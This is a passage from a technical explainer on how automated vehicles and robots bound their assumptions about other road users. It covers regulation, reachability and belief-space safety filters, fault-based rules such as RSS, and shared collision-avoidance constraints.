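The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes technical standards, has also addressed this problem. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) contrasts assuming that someone could jump sideways into the road at any moment with assuming only what experience makes reasonably foreseeable. The resulting standard, IEEE 2846-2022, contains a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers of safety models have to consider. The values for these assumptions are chosen separately, and IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* describes ways to choose them for a given type of scenario, road and set of nearby objects. Two manufacturers can therefore consider the same assumptions and arrive at different braking limits.

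Binding rules also use foreseeability. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, and it requires that they not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* reports that the regulation provides two driver models for three types of motorway event. These models determine which scenarios count as preventable, and the automated car must avoid an accident in those scenarios.

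In June 2026 a UN forum voted for the first global rules on fully autonomous driving (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The rules are not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the draft regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, so the earliest it can be adopted is the end of January 2027.

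The new rules set no fixed test procedures. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show in a safety case, a documented argument with supporting evidence, that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Regulators check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to let manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver does, without favouring any one method. An engineer who assumes that lead vehicles never brake harder than 6 m/s² would have to defend that figure in the safety case.

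Excessive caution can also break the rules, because the draft regulation includes a provision on unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a British proposal to clarify that joining a motorway, slowing for traffic lights and waiting at a turn are normal interactions, even though others may have to adapt their speed. Crawling past every pedestrian in case one jumps out would be harder to defend as normal.

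### Legal behaviour

Engineers can use traffic law as a public list of actions to remove. In set-based prediction, a planner takes the forward reachable set of each road user and removes the positions that user could reach only by breaking a rule. Chiu and colleagues cite two 2018 papers that use such sets. Koschi and colleagues predicted where pedestrians could go under formalised traffic rules, and Pek and Althoff planned fail-safe trajectories that avoid every position in the predicted sets.

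A fail-safe planner works in short cycles. In each cycle, it plans a path for the next fraction of a second, followed by a manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe stop. If the path and the manoeuvre both avoid every predicted position of other road users, the car follows the path. Otherwise, it carries out the stopping manoeuvre it verified in the previous cycle. The car always has a verified way to stop, so it stays safe as long as other road users remain within their predicted positions.

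The planner needs these sets only for the few seconds until the ego car has stopped, so they have little time to grow. But as with the delivery robot, the car must count as safe once it stops, even if someone could still drive into it.

Removing illegal actions makes the biggest difference on an ordinary two-way road. Suppose the ego car and an oncoming car each drive at 14 m/s in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, with 1.7 m between their sides. The ego car needs 2.8 s to stop, again braking at 6 m/s² after 0.5 s. If the oncoming driver may cross the centre line, the ego car is guaranteed to stop in time only while the other car is more than 63 m away. If the oncoming car can accelerate sideways at up to 4 m/s², the danger ends once it is within 17 m, because it can no longer cross over before the cars have passed each other. Between those distances, for about 1.6 s, the oncoming car could hit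 the ego car before it stops. To avoid this, the ego car would have to stop for every oncoming car. If the law forbids crossing the line and the engineer assumes that drivers obey, the ego car does not have to slow down.

Some people routinely break the law, so the assumption that they obey it can fail. Suppose an ego car needs 5 s to clear a junction and sees a car 75 m away on the main road. At the speed limit of 50 km/h, that car arrives after 5.4 s. At 60 km/h, it arrives after 4.5 s, while the ego car is still in the way. Speeding by 10 km/h is easy to foresee, so the legal limit is too low a bound on the other car's speed here.

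In other cases legal limits are too wide. A leader may lawfully brake at 8 m/s² for a child, so assuming that it obeys traffic law does not shorten the 18.3 m gap. An engineer can combine the two approaches by removing actions that are both illegal and rare. Some agents, such as animals, are not bound by traffic law, so it cannot be used to rule out a deer crossing the line. GlobalAutoRegs records a proposal to include animals in the UN regulation's definition of other road users. Experts replied that the draft already treated animals as relevant to the driving task.

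Chiu and colleagues object that even these planners are too conservative, because they must stay clear of the whole predicted set throughout the manoeuvre, even though a momentarily distracted driver usually looks up again.

### Hostility for a limited time

Chiu and colleagues build that idea into a game. The ego car plans 15 s ahead and imagines that the others are hostile until a time H and cooperative afterwards. Each of the other agents minimises its total cost:

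J = ∫₀ᴴ c_hostile dt + ∫ from H to 15 s of c_coop dt

In the hostile phase, the cost includes the squared distance to the ego car, so the agent gains by getting closer. In the cooperative phase, it includes a penalty that applies only when the distance r is below a desired minimum R:

(R − r)² if r < R, otherwise 0

Other terms can penalise leaving the middle of the lane, departing from a preferred speed and using large control inputs. Only the ego car has a hard constraint to keep the distance above R, which makes it responsible for its own safety.

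In the first simulation, two cars approach each other on a straight road. With H = 0, the ego car stays close to its lane because it assumes the other car will make room. With H = 5 s, it plans to swerve outwards. This small change is enough to deter the imagined opponent, because any collision would now happen after the hostile phase. In the second simulation, an oncoming car turns left across the ego car's path while a pedestrian is on the crossing. With H = 1 s, the ego car plans to speed up and swerve right, again so that any collision would come too late to benefit a hostile agent. Each plan took less than 0.75 s to compute.

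These plans carry no worst-case guarantee, because the solver looks for an approximate local Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by slightly changing its strategy. A very different attack could be much worse for the ego car, and the solver would not find it. The imagined opponent is also milder than the one in the Isaacs equation, because it minimises distance over time rather than trying to cause a collision, and in the hostile phase it already accounts for the cooperative costs it will face later.

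A reachability calculation can prove safety under the same assumption, as it did earlier for a gap of 5.3 m and a leader that brakes fully for only 1 s. If the leader keeps braking, the follower hits it 0.4 s after that second ends, at a closing speed of 5.8 m/s. Repeated braking is also dangerous. After the first second of braking and the follower's response, both cars are driving at 12 m/s with no gap between them, so even light braking by the leader would cause a collision. The assumption must therefore also state how long the leader waits before it may brake again.

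Data on how long drivers look away could justify a value for H. Chiu and colleagues instead suggest choosing the longest hostile phase that changes the ego car's plan only slightly. This keeps performance high, but it bases the assumption on how much caution reduces performance rather than on how long drivers are distracted. They also propose moving the hostile phase to the end of the planning period, for instance when the ego car approaches a junction where someone might run a red light.

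### A limit on how many agents misbehave

The engineer can also limit how many agents use their worst actions, without ruling those actions out for any particular agent. Of the n other agents, at most k are assumed to do anything physically possible, and the rest are assumed to keep to a smaller set of normal actions. Lowering k leaves fewer combinations of actions to guard against, so the safe set never shrinks and may grow.

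This helps when the follower's escape route depends on a third car. Suppose the follower can avoid the leader by moving 2 m sideways into the next lane, accelerating at up to 5 m/s² after its 0.5 s delay. The move takes 1.4 s, during which the leader's full braking closes the gap by 7.8 m. But a car in the next lane is only 2 m behind the follower's rear bumper. If that car holds its speed, a 7.8 m gap to the leader is enough. If it speeds up at 3 m/s², it gains more than 2 m and hits the follower. With k = 1, only the leader is assumed to misbehave, so the swerve is safe. With k = 2, the third car may misbehave too, and the follower needs its original 18.3 m.

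The wording of the limit matters. If at most one agent may misbehave at any moment, the car in the next lane can turn hostile as soon as the leader has stopped, and it is now 2 m behind the follower. The calculation above needs the stronger assumption that only one agent misbehaves during the whole encounter. The safety value function then has to include a list M of the agents that have misbehaved so far:

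V(x, M) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d and M′ of V(f(x, u, d), M′) }

The updated list M′ contains every agent in M and has at most k members. Agents outside M′ take only normal actions. The ego agent knows M when it acts, but not who will misbehave next. With five other agents, the engineer has to compute 6 versions of V for k = 1 and 16 for k = 2. Solving a separate game for each agent that might misbehave would not be enough, because the ego agent could need a different action in each game before it knows which game it is in.

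The limit doesn't help if one hostile agent is enough to cause a collision, as with the car caught between two others. It also relies heavily on dangerous acts being independent. In the earlier example of five drivers, independence makes the probability of two dangerous acts at once one in a billion. If 1% of dangerous acts come with a second one, because both drivers are reacting to the same obstacle, the probability rises to about one in two million, or 500 times as high.

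### Fault and collisions

When the other agent acts outside the assumed limits and a collision follows, the designer may still be able to show that the ego agent was not at fault, though people disagree about how much that is worth.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes an accident, because no car can be sure of never being in one. In their example, a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop one of them from driving into it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. They also prove that if every car on a multi-lane road follows their rules, there are no collisions.

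The rules achieve this by giving each car duties that never contradict one another. In the earlier example of the lorry 5 m behind the ego car, the ego car had to brake for the leader and hold its speed for the lorry. RSS requires only the braking, since keeping a safe gap behind the ego car is the lorry driver's duty. Each neighbour can then only lower the limit on the ego car's acceleration, so the ego car satisfies every limit by obeying the lowest one. The rules therefore take little computation to check, even in heavy traffic. But the lorry still hits the ego car at 3 m/s, and assigning blame to the lorry driver does not soften the impact for the ego car's passengers.

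Blame also depends on the chosen numbers. Under RSS, a leader with a car too close behind must not brake harder than B. If regulators set B to 8 m/s², a driver who brakes at that rate for a child has responded properly. If they set it to 6 m/s², the same driver has broken the rule, and the driver who hits them from behind may have done everything required. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as fundamentally social, because it depends on what a society accepts. People therefore have to decide how hard a driver may brake before a rear-end collision becomes that driver's fault.

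RSS addresses part of this problem by also requiring the ego car to avoid a collision when another car breaks the rules, if it can do so without breaking its own duties to others. A follower 32.0 m behind would then have to brake harder than 4 m/s², and braking at 6 m/s² would prevent the collision. RSS does not prove that the evasive manoeuvre will succeed, since the manoeuvre only has to work if the other car continues as it is. UN Regulation No. 157 similarly requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.

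Chiu and colleagues point out another weakness in some planners that guarantee only that the ego car won't be at fault. These planners rely on predictions from a separate module and ignore how others react to the ego car. A car that often brakes sharply might never be at fault under such a definition, yet other drivers might keep hitting it.

Engineers can detect this by counting all collisions as well as those the ego car caused. Suppose human drivers have four collisions per million kilometres and cause two of them, while an automated fleet has five and causes none. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. If the collisions are equally severe, the fleet's risk is unreasonable by this definition,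 even though it caused none of them.

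## Updating the assumptions from the other agent's behaviour

The limits in the previous section stay fixed throughout an encounter, whatever the other agent does. A follower that assumes the leader will brake at no more than 6 m/s² keeps that assumption even after the leader brakes at 7 m/s². Most human drivers would then leave more room. An ego agent can do the same if it uses its observations to update the assumed action set during the encounter. Narrowing the set recovers performance, but safety then also depends on widening it again in time.

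### Trust in a prediction model

The method began with a way to detect when a prediction has stopped being reliable. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used a common model of human choice, in which people usually take the action that benefits them most:

P(d | x) = exp(β × R(x, d)) / sum over all d′ of exp(β × R(x, d′))

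Here R(x, d) is the benefit of action d in state x. For someone walking to a known goal, R is minus the total distance they would walk by taking step d and then going straight to the goal. Researchers usually call β the person's rationality. When β = 0 the person moves at random, and when β is very large they almost always take the best step.

Fisac and colleagues instead treat β as a measure of trust in the model. A person who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but the detour looks irrational if the spill is missing from the robot's map. A low β then means that the robot should stop relying on the model's predictions, whatever the reason for the mismatch.

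Suppose a person far from the goal can step 1 m towards it, away from it, left or right. A sidestep lengthens the walk by about 1 m, and a step away lengthens it by 2 m. With β = 10, the model gives the step towards the goal a probability of 99.99% and each sidestep 0.0045%. With β = 0.05, all four steps have probabilities between 24% and 26%.

The robot starts with a belief of 50% in each value of β. After each step, it multiplies each probability by how likely the observed step is under that value, then rescales the two to add up to 100%. One step towards the goal raises the belief in β = 10 to 79%. A single sidestep then cuts it to below 0.1%, so the predictions spread almost evenly in every direction. Six more steps towards the goal would be needed to bring the belief back above 50%. Fisac and colleagues speed up this recovery by mixing in a little of the 50/50 belief between updates,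 which gives old observations less weight. With a mix of 5%, three steps are enough.

In one experiment, a small simulated drone flew among replayed recordings of 48 walks by 16 people. One version of the drone updated β, which sets how closely people are assumed to follow the drone's model of them, by weighing about ten possible values. The planner rejected any point on a path where the predicted collision probability exceeded 1%. When people walked straight to a goal in the model, updating β made little difference. When they walked around an unmapped coffee spill, the updating drone kept further away from them than drones with β fixed at 0.05 or 10, and arrived sooner. When people headed for a goal missing from the model, all three drones kept similar distances, but the updating one was several seconds faster.

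Low trust is still a much milder assumption than the worst case. The drone flew at up to 0.25 m/s in each direction and people walked at about 1 m/s, so a person determined to catch it in the small test room would eventually have succeeded. A low β makes every direction about equally likely, so a long chase is very unlikely under the model. The recorded people could not chase the drone, because it was not there when they walked. The planner also estimated a whole path's collision probability as the highest probability at any single moment, which can understate the risk.

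Early versions were slow to compute. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that earlier demonstrations involved slow robots and at most two people. They sample many possible future paths in parallel on a graphics processor, and update both β and the person's likely goal. Their predictions run 125 times a second, about 300 times faster than an equivalent method on an ordinary processor. They used these predictions to drive a real robot among several people.

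### Reachable sets that change with the evidence

Updating β helps only if the robot's new predictions cover the places the person might go. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) give an example in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*. The robot's model contains two goals, but the person walks straight between them. A standard probabilistic predictor assigned too little probability to the positions straight ahead, and the robot collided with the person.

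Bansal and colleagues use probabilities only to separate likely actions from unlikely ones. Their predictor treats an action as possible if its probability under the current belief reaches a threshold. It then computes where the person could go and how the belief would change along the way. A predictor that discards unlikely paths may discard a path of five actions with a probability of 30% each, because their joint probability is only 0.24%. A rule that compares each action separately with a threshold of 20% keeps all five.

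The beliefs can be wrong without making the set too small, as long as every action that is likely for the person's true goal stays above the threshold. But it is a forward reachable set, so a planner that avoids it still does not account for the ego agent's ability to react later.

A second difficulty is that the set has to change whenever trust does, and computing a new one takes too long while driving. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, solved this by computing a family of sets in advance. In their method, a neural network called Trajectron++ predicts a bell curve for each of another driver's controls, steering and acceleration. The middle part of each curve becomes the assumed range for that control. When the driver does something to which the network gave a low probability, trust falls and the curves widen, by a factor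 of up to almost six in their tests.

Nakamura and Bansal added the ends of these ranges to the state as variables that stay constant, then trained a DeepReach network on the resulting 14-variable problem. The car can then get the set for a new range just by querying the network, which took 3.7 ms on average.

They tested this on two traffic scenes in which an ego car approached a junction at 21 m/s. In the first, another driver made a U-turn from the rightmost lane, which Trajectron++ did not predict. With the trust estimate, the ego car detected the danger 52 m before the stop line and stopped by braking at 4.2 m/s². Without it, the car detected the danger only 10 m before the line. Even braking at 10 m/s², it needed 22 m to stop, so it entered the junction and hit the other car. In the second scene, a driver ran a stop sign, and the warning distances were 48 m with the trust estimate and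 6 m without it. In both scenes, the trust estimate recovered once the predictions began to match the manoeuvre.

Nakamura and Bansal chose both scenes because they are rare in the dataset, and tuned the lowest level of trust by hand so that the car was safe in both. The widest range, used at the lowest trust, is also far from a physical limit. They kept only the middle 7.5% of each curve, so this range covers only about 41% of the original prediction for each control. The set contains every combination of such actions over 3 s, so it is more cautious than that figure suggests, but a driver can still easily leave it.

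#### Learning only from observed actions

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, use no prediction model. They draw the smallest ellipse that contains another car's observed accelerations and some initial values that the designer supplies, and enlarge it when a new acceleration falls outside. They point out that the method is compatible with worst-case analysis if the initial values include the worst-case actions. But the ellipse never shrinks, so starting with those values gives up the performance the method is meant to recover.

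If the assumed limits start too small, the agent can learn the true ones too late. Suppose a follower at 20 m/s has only seen its leader brake at up to 3 m/s² and takes this as the limit. Because the follower can brake twice as hard, it considers a gap of less than 1 m sufficient. If the leader then brakes at 8 m/s², the follower can update the limit immediately, but it now needs 18.3 m. A follower that kept the smaller gap was already too close before it observed the harder braking. The safety analysis therefore has to include how the ego agent's information will change.

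### A game over positions and beliefs

Hu and colleagues include it by making the belief part of the state. They give the other agent a type θ, such as pedestrian or Segway rider, and each type has its own action set D_θ. Write b(θ) for the probability the ego agent assigns to type θ. The joint state is z = (x, b), where x again holds the positions and speeds. After each step, the physical state changes as before and the belief changes with the observed movement:

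F(z, u, d) = (f(x, u, d), the updated belief)

The ego agent guards against a type only while its probability is at least ε, a threshold the designer chooses. The assumed action set is therefore

D(z) = all actions in D_θ for every type θ with b(θ) ≥ ε

and the Isaacs equation becomes

V(z) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d in D(z) of V(F(z, u, d)) }

The failure set still depends only on the physical state, because a wrong belief is harmful only if it leads to a collision. The paper's version of the equation also requires the ego agent to reach a goal and takes the worst case over bounded disturbances and measurement errors.

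The safety proof works as it did for the original equation, but only if the other agent chooses from D(z). Hu and colleagues call this condition the inference hypothesis. It requires that, at every moment, the other agent's next action is possible for at least one type whose probability is at or above the threshold. The belief can favour the wrong type, as long as at least one type that meets the threshold allows the agent's next action.

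#### Dropping the rider

In the road-crossing simulation described earlier, a pedestrian can move at −2 to 2 m/s and a Segway rider at −8 to 0 m/s, with negative speeds meaning movement towards the car's path. Suppose the initial belief gives the two types equal probability, each observation is twice as likely for a pedestrian as for a Segway rider, and the threshold is 0.2.

| Observations | Pedestrian | Rider | Speeds the car guards against |
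|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | −8 to 2 m/s |
| 1 | 66.7% | 33.3% | −8 to 2 m/s |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | −8 to 2 m/s |
| 3 | 88.9% | 11.1% | −2 to 2 m/s |

After two observations the rider is exactly at the threshold and still counts. The third observation removes it.

This can spare the car from braking at all. In the earlier example, a car driving at 10 m/s never had to slow down for a pedestrian 40 m ahead and 4 m to the side of its path. A rider could cover those 4 m in 0.5 s, so a car that always allows for a rider has to slow down. If the car makes an observation every 0.1 s, it stops allowing for a rider after 3 m, while it still has plenty of room to brake.

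The equation accounts for this from the start. An opponent who wants to use the rider's speed later has to keep the rider's probability above the threshold, which limits how they can move now. V can therefore be higher at 50-50 than if the car had to guard against both types for the whole encounter.

#### Bringing the rider back

The car never rules out a type permanently. If the next observation is twice as likely for a rider as for a pedestrian, the rider's probability rises from 11.1% back to 20%, and the car again guards against speeds up to 8 m/s. A long record of pedestrian-like movement slows this recovery. After ten pedestrian-like observations, the rider's probability is 0.1%, and it takes eight rider-like observations to return to 20%. Those eight observations take 0.8 s, during which a rider at full speed covers 6.4 m.

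The proof may already have failed by the time the car considers a rider again. In Hu and colleagues' model, the likelihood of a movement follows a bell curve centred on the middle of each type's velocity range, which is 0 m/s for a pedestrian and −4 m/s for a rider. If the curves have the same spread, only an approach faster than 2 m/s counts as evidence for a rider. Once the car has dropped the rider type, the inference hypothesis rules out such an approach. In this example, the car can therefore restore that type only because of a measurement error or after the hypothesis has been violated.

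The car could soon rule out that a person waiting at the kerb is a rider, because it treats standing still as evidence of a pedestrian. If the person is a rider who then sets off at 8 m/s and stops in the car's path, a car 10 m away cannot stop in time.

### Comparing the policies

The earlier comparison between this belief-space policy and a fully robust one, which never drops a type, used a simplified problem with five state variables, small enough to solve on a grid. Hu and colleagues also tested an optimistic policy, which considers only the most likely type, and a contingency policy, which guards against every type above the threshold but does not plan for a dropped type to return. They ran 1,000 trials per policy with people who obeyed the inference hypothesis at a threshold of 0.2, then another 1,000 with people who could also act like types whose probability was as low as 0.05.

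| Policy | Failures, hypothesis holds | Mean time | Failures, hypothesis broken | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Belief-space | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |
| Fully robust | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |

When the hypothesis held, the belief-space policy had no failures and recovered 87% of the time difference between the fully robust and optimistic policies. The contingency policy used the same threshold but failed in 31 trials, which shows the value of planning for changes in the belief. The belief-space policy's lack of failures mainly confirms that the calculation was accurate, because the simulated people's behaviour satisfied the proof's assumption.

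When people broke the hypothesis, the belief-space policy lost most of its safety advantage over the contingency policy, and it saved only about 44 s of driving per additional failure compared with the fully robust policy. In practice, only some people would break the hypothesis. If a failure causes 40,000 s of lost time (the low figure from the earlier break-even calculation), the belief-space policy is worthwhile only if such people appear in fewer than about 1 in 900 encounters.

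### When more pessimism gave less safety

In the larger test, the car had to infer both the person's type and which of nine roadside places they were heading for. The test had 18 state variables, too many to compute on a grid, so Hu and colleagues trained neural networks for the policies and the hostile opponents. Leaving the road also counted as a failure, and trials timed out after 10 s. The table compares the belief-space and fully robust policies over 1,000 trials with each kind of simulated person.

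| Simulated person | Belief-space: failed | Belief-space: failed or timed out | Robust: failed | Robust: failed or timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, obeys the hypothesis | 5.7% | 5.9% | 22.3% | 84.6% |
| Hostile, may break the hypothesis | 36.4% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 84.4% |
| Hostile, ignores the car's belief | 1.0% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 81.2% |
| Walks imperfectly towards a goal | 0.5% | 0.7% | 5.2% | 54.5% |

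*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) reports results for the same system. The belief-space filter was safe in 94.3% of 1,000 trials and completed 99.8%, while a learned filter without beliefs was safe in 77.7% and completed 37.6%. These safe rates exactly match the failure rates in the first row, so they probably come from the same trials and are not independent confirmation. The completion rates appear to count every trial that did not time out, including crashes. In the 2023 figures, 94.1% of trials with the belief-space filter and 15.4% with the learned filter ended safely at the goal.

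Unexpectedly, the filter with the more pessimistic assumption was less safe. An exact robust policy cannot fail from a state inside its safe set, and the version computed on a grid never failed in the smaller test. So the extra failures must come from learning errors, or from trials that began in states where no policy could guarantee safety against both types.

Hu explains that a learned filter can become too defensive, or learn a safe set much smaller than the true one, if the opponent may take any action at any time. Defensive driving can then be risky itself. The robust car timed out in about 62% of trials with the first kind of opponent, so it often spent longer near a hostile person than the belief-space car did. A longer encounter makes a failure more likely if the learned policy has some chance of making a mistake every second. The car can also leave the road by swerving away from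 a person.

The ranking reverses in the second row. When the hostile person could break the inference hypothesis, the belief-space policy failed more than four times as often as the robust one. The robust policy's failure rate also fell from 22.3% to 8.1%, although the opponent had more available actions. A perfect opponent would do at least as much damage with more actions, so these trained opponents were not the worst possible. A better opponent could raise all the failure rates in the table.

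Hu ran a further 20,000 simulations to certify the belief-space filter statistically. In 475 of them, the person's actions went outside the inferred limits, and 338 of those (71%) ended in failure. The failure rate in the remaining simulations was about 0.5%, so most failures occurred in the few simulations where the inferred limits were too narrow.

#### Predictions from a neural network

The belief can also come from a neural network instead of a short list of types. In their largest test, Hu and colleagues used the Motion Transformer, a network that predicts 64 possible paths for another vehicle. Each path adds a predicted acceleration, a steering angle and a probability to the belief, so the joint state has 192 belief variables and eight physical ones.

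The ego car had to cross a junction from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, while a hostile oncoming driver suddenly turned left. The belief-space policy slowed early and crossed safely. The robust policy also crossed, but with sharper evasive movements. A planner that kept replanning around the latest predictions collided. In two other encounters, the car swerved off the road under the robust policy but not under the belief-space policy. All three methods crossed safely when the other vehicle repeated its recorded, non-hostile drive.

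*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) says belief-space filters are effective at reducing conservativeness in driving scenarios from this dataset. The 2023 tests provide only examples to support this, because they used a single junction and hand-designed failure sets.

### Opponents that hide their type

An opponent can exploit the update rule by moving in a way that fits several types. With the two bell curves above, someone approaching at exactly 2 m/s is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a rider, so the belief stays at 50-50 however long the car watches. The opponent gets closer at a pedestrian's top speed and can still speed up to a rider's.

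The guarantee still holds under this kind of deception because both types remain above the threshold, so the minimum in the Isaacs equation already includes the opponent's later switch to 8 m/s. But the car has to keep guarding against both types, and loses some of the time it could have saved. The opponent in the 18-variable test was trained only to make the car fail, yet it learned to deceive in this way. Hu found that it kept the car's belief close to even.

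The ego agent can respond by making the opponent reveal its type. In one trial, the opponent alternated between pedestrian-like and rider-like movements for 4.4 s as the car approached. The car then steered left. To stay in its way, the opponent had to move in the positive direction, which a rider cannot do. The car could then treat the opponent as a pedestrian, so it turned right and passed in front. It did this without being programmed to test the opponent's type. V depends on the next belief as well as the next position, so an action that produces useful information can have a higher value.

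If the car only watches, an ambiguous opponent can delay it for a long time. Bansal and colleagues calculated the shortest and longest time a robot needs to recognise someone who walks almost straight, if it starts out 90% sure that the person moves at random. The robot becomes 90% sure of the opposite after 3.2 s if the person walks exactly straight, and after 11.2 s if they keep walking 15° off course, the least informative direction that still counts as likely for their type. A car driving at 10 m/s covers 32 m in the first case and 112 m in the second. To be safe against deception, a planner has to guard against both types for the longer time.

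An opponent can also exploit a neural predictor. In the junction test, Hu and colleagues found that small changes in the other car's driving could shift the predictions sharply within a short time, and the hostile driver learned to use this. A planner that treats each prediction as reliable until the next one arrives has no defence against such a driver.

A bad initial belief can do similar harm without deception. In another 18-variable trial, the car started 92% sure that a person would not cross the road, and gave each of the other eight goals 1%, below the threshold of 5%. The person crossed, then abruptly turned back, which broke the inference hypothesis. The belief-space car restored the missing goals quickly enough to pass safely. The optimistic car hit the person after 6.2 s, and the contingency car hit them after 6.7 s. The robust car stopped and was still waiting when the trial ended.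 This is one favourable case, and the belief-space policy failed to recover from a broken hypothesis 36.4% of the time.

### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of 0.2 is less cautious than it may sound. When the car in the worked example stops allowing for the possibility that the person is a rider, that possibility still has a probability of 11.1%. If this probability is accurate, one in nine people whom the car treats as pedestrians at that moment is a rider. The guarantee does not cover riders who use their extra speed, though not all of them will.

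Lowering the threshold can add little delay if the evidence is strong. If each observation is twice as likely from a pedestrian as from a rider, the car needs five observations to drop the rider type at a threshold of 0.05 and ten at 0.001, which take 1 s at ten observations per second. If each observation is only 1.1 times as likely from a pedestrian, the car needs 15 observations at a threshold of 0.2 and 73 at 0.001, so at the lower threshold it has to guard against a rider for more than 7 s. At a threshold of 0, it never drops a type, and the policy is fully robust again.

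These figures assume that each observation adds independent evidence. Ten measurements taken during one second of someone standing still mostly repeat the same fact, but the update treats them as ten separate facts. If together they provide only as much evidence as one observation, the rider's probability should be 33% instead of 0.1%. Lowering the threshold does not solve this, because the calculated probability can fall below almost any threshold if the person stands still long enough.

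Hu and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by testing the inference on a large dataset. The engineer can replay recorded encounters, update the belief at each step, and count how often the person's next action falls outside D(z). This directly measures failures of the inference hypothesis, including those caused by repeated evidence. As with hostile drivers, showing that such failures are rare takes a lot of data. The recordings must also include people reacting to the car as they would on the road, because a rider in a replayed recording cannot react when the car stops allowing for them.

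## Dividing the duty to avoid collisions among agents

An ego agent needs beliefs about the other agent because it cannot know what that agent will do next. In a warehouse fleet or a drone swarm, however, one designer may have programmed all the machines. Each machine can then rely on its neighbours to share the work of avoiding collisions, which leaves it more room to move than if it had to guard against anything they might do. The safety proof covers the whole group, but it holds only while every machine does its share of that work.

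### One constraint, two controls

Suppose two robots approach each other on a straight line. Each can drive at any speed from −2 to 2 m/s, where positive speeds bring it closer to the other, and can change speed instantly. Let h be the distance between them beyond the permitted minimum. With h as the control barrier function, the constraint is

u₁ + u₂ ≤ h

Here u₁ and u₂ are the speeds in m/s and h is in metres, so the robots may use up at most h metres of margin per second. With steps of 0.1 s, they must keep at least 90% of h at every step.

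Robot 1 chooses only u₁, so it has to assume something about u₂. If it assumes the worst case, u₂ = 2 m/s, it can drive no faster than h − 2. If the robots instead share the constraint, robot 1 keeps to u₁ ≤ αh and robot 2 to u₂ ≤ (1 − α)h, with α between 0 and 1. Adding the two inequalities gives the original constraint, u₁ + u₂ ≤ h, so the pair is safe even though neither robot knows the other's speed. *Risk-aware Safe Control for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via Dynamic Responsibility Allocation* (Lyu, Luo and Dolan, 2023) proves that its robots are safe by the same addition.

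The table shows what happens from a margin of 3 m if each robot drives as fast as its rule allows.

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Margin after 1 s | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the worst | Assumes the worst | 2.14 m | Settles at 2 m |
| Takes half | Takes half | 1.10 m | Shrinks towards 0 |
| Assumes the worst | Keeps coming at 2 m/s | 1.10 m | Shrinks towards 0 |
| Takes half | Keeps coming at 2 m/s | 0.25 m | Gone after 1.1 s |

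Two robots that both assume the worst stop 2 m short of the permitted distance, because each reserves room for an approach that the other never makes. They could never hand over a parcel if that required coming within 0.5 m of the permitted distance. Robots that share the duty equally get that close in 1.8 s. But if robot 2 ignores its share, robot 1 keeps driving forwards as the margin shrinks and stops only when h reaches zero. A robot that assumes the worst starts to back away when the margin is 2 m, and it keeps some margin for as long as it has room to retreat.

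Some of the 2 m standoff comes from the barrier constraint itself. If the constraint let the safety margin h shrink at up to 4h metres per second, the robots would stop at 0.5 m even under worst-case assumptions. A robot facing an attacker would then have to change its speed at up to 16 m/s², compared with 4 m/s² under the original constraint. An engineer whose robots can brake hard should therefore try letting the margin shrink faster before relying on cooperation.

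The second and third rows have the same margin, so one cautious robot is enough to protect the pair, and the other can drive freely. The standoff arises only when both robots guard against the same danger.

### From velocity obstacles to barrier certificates

Roboticists first divided the duty equally in methods that choose each robot's velocity. A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision if the other agent kept its present velocity. If two robots both avoid this set, each makes the whole correction needed to prevent the collision. With the way clear, both turn back towards their goals, which puts them on a collision course again. In 2008, Jur van den Berg, Ming Lin and Dinesh Manocha introduced reciprocal velocity obstacles, in which each robot makes half the correction on the assumption that the other will make the rest.

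Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, a popular successor, also began with equal responsibility, and other researchers then varied the shares (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024, *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*). One variant picks the shares that let both agents stay closest to their preferred velocities. Remy and colleagues object that this reflects what is convenient for the agents, whereas people follow social norms.

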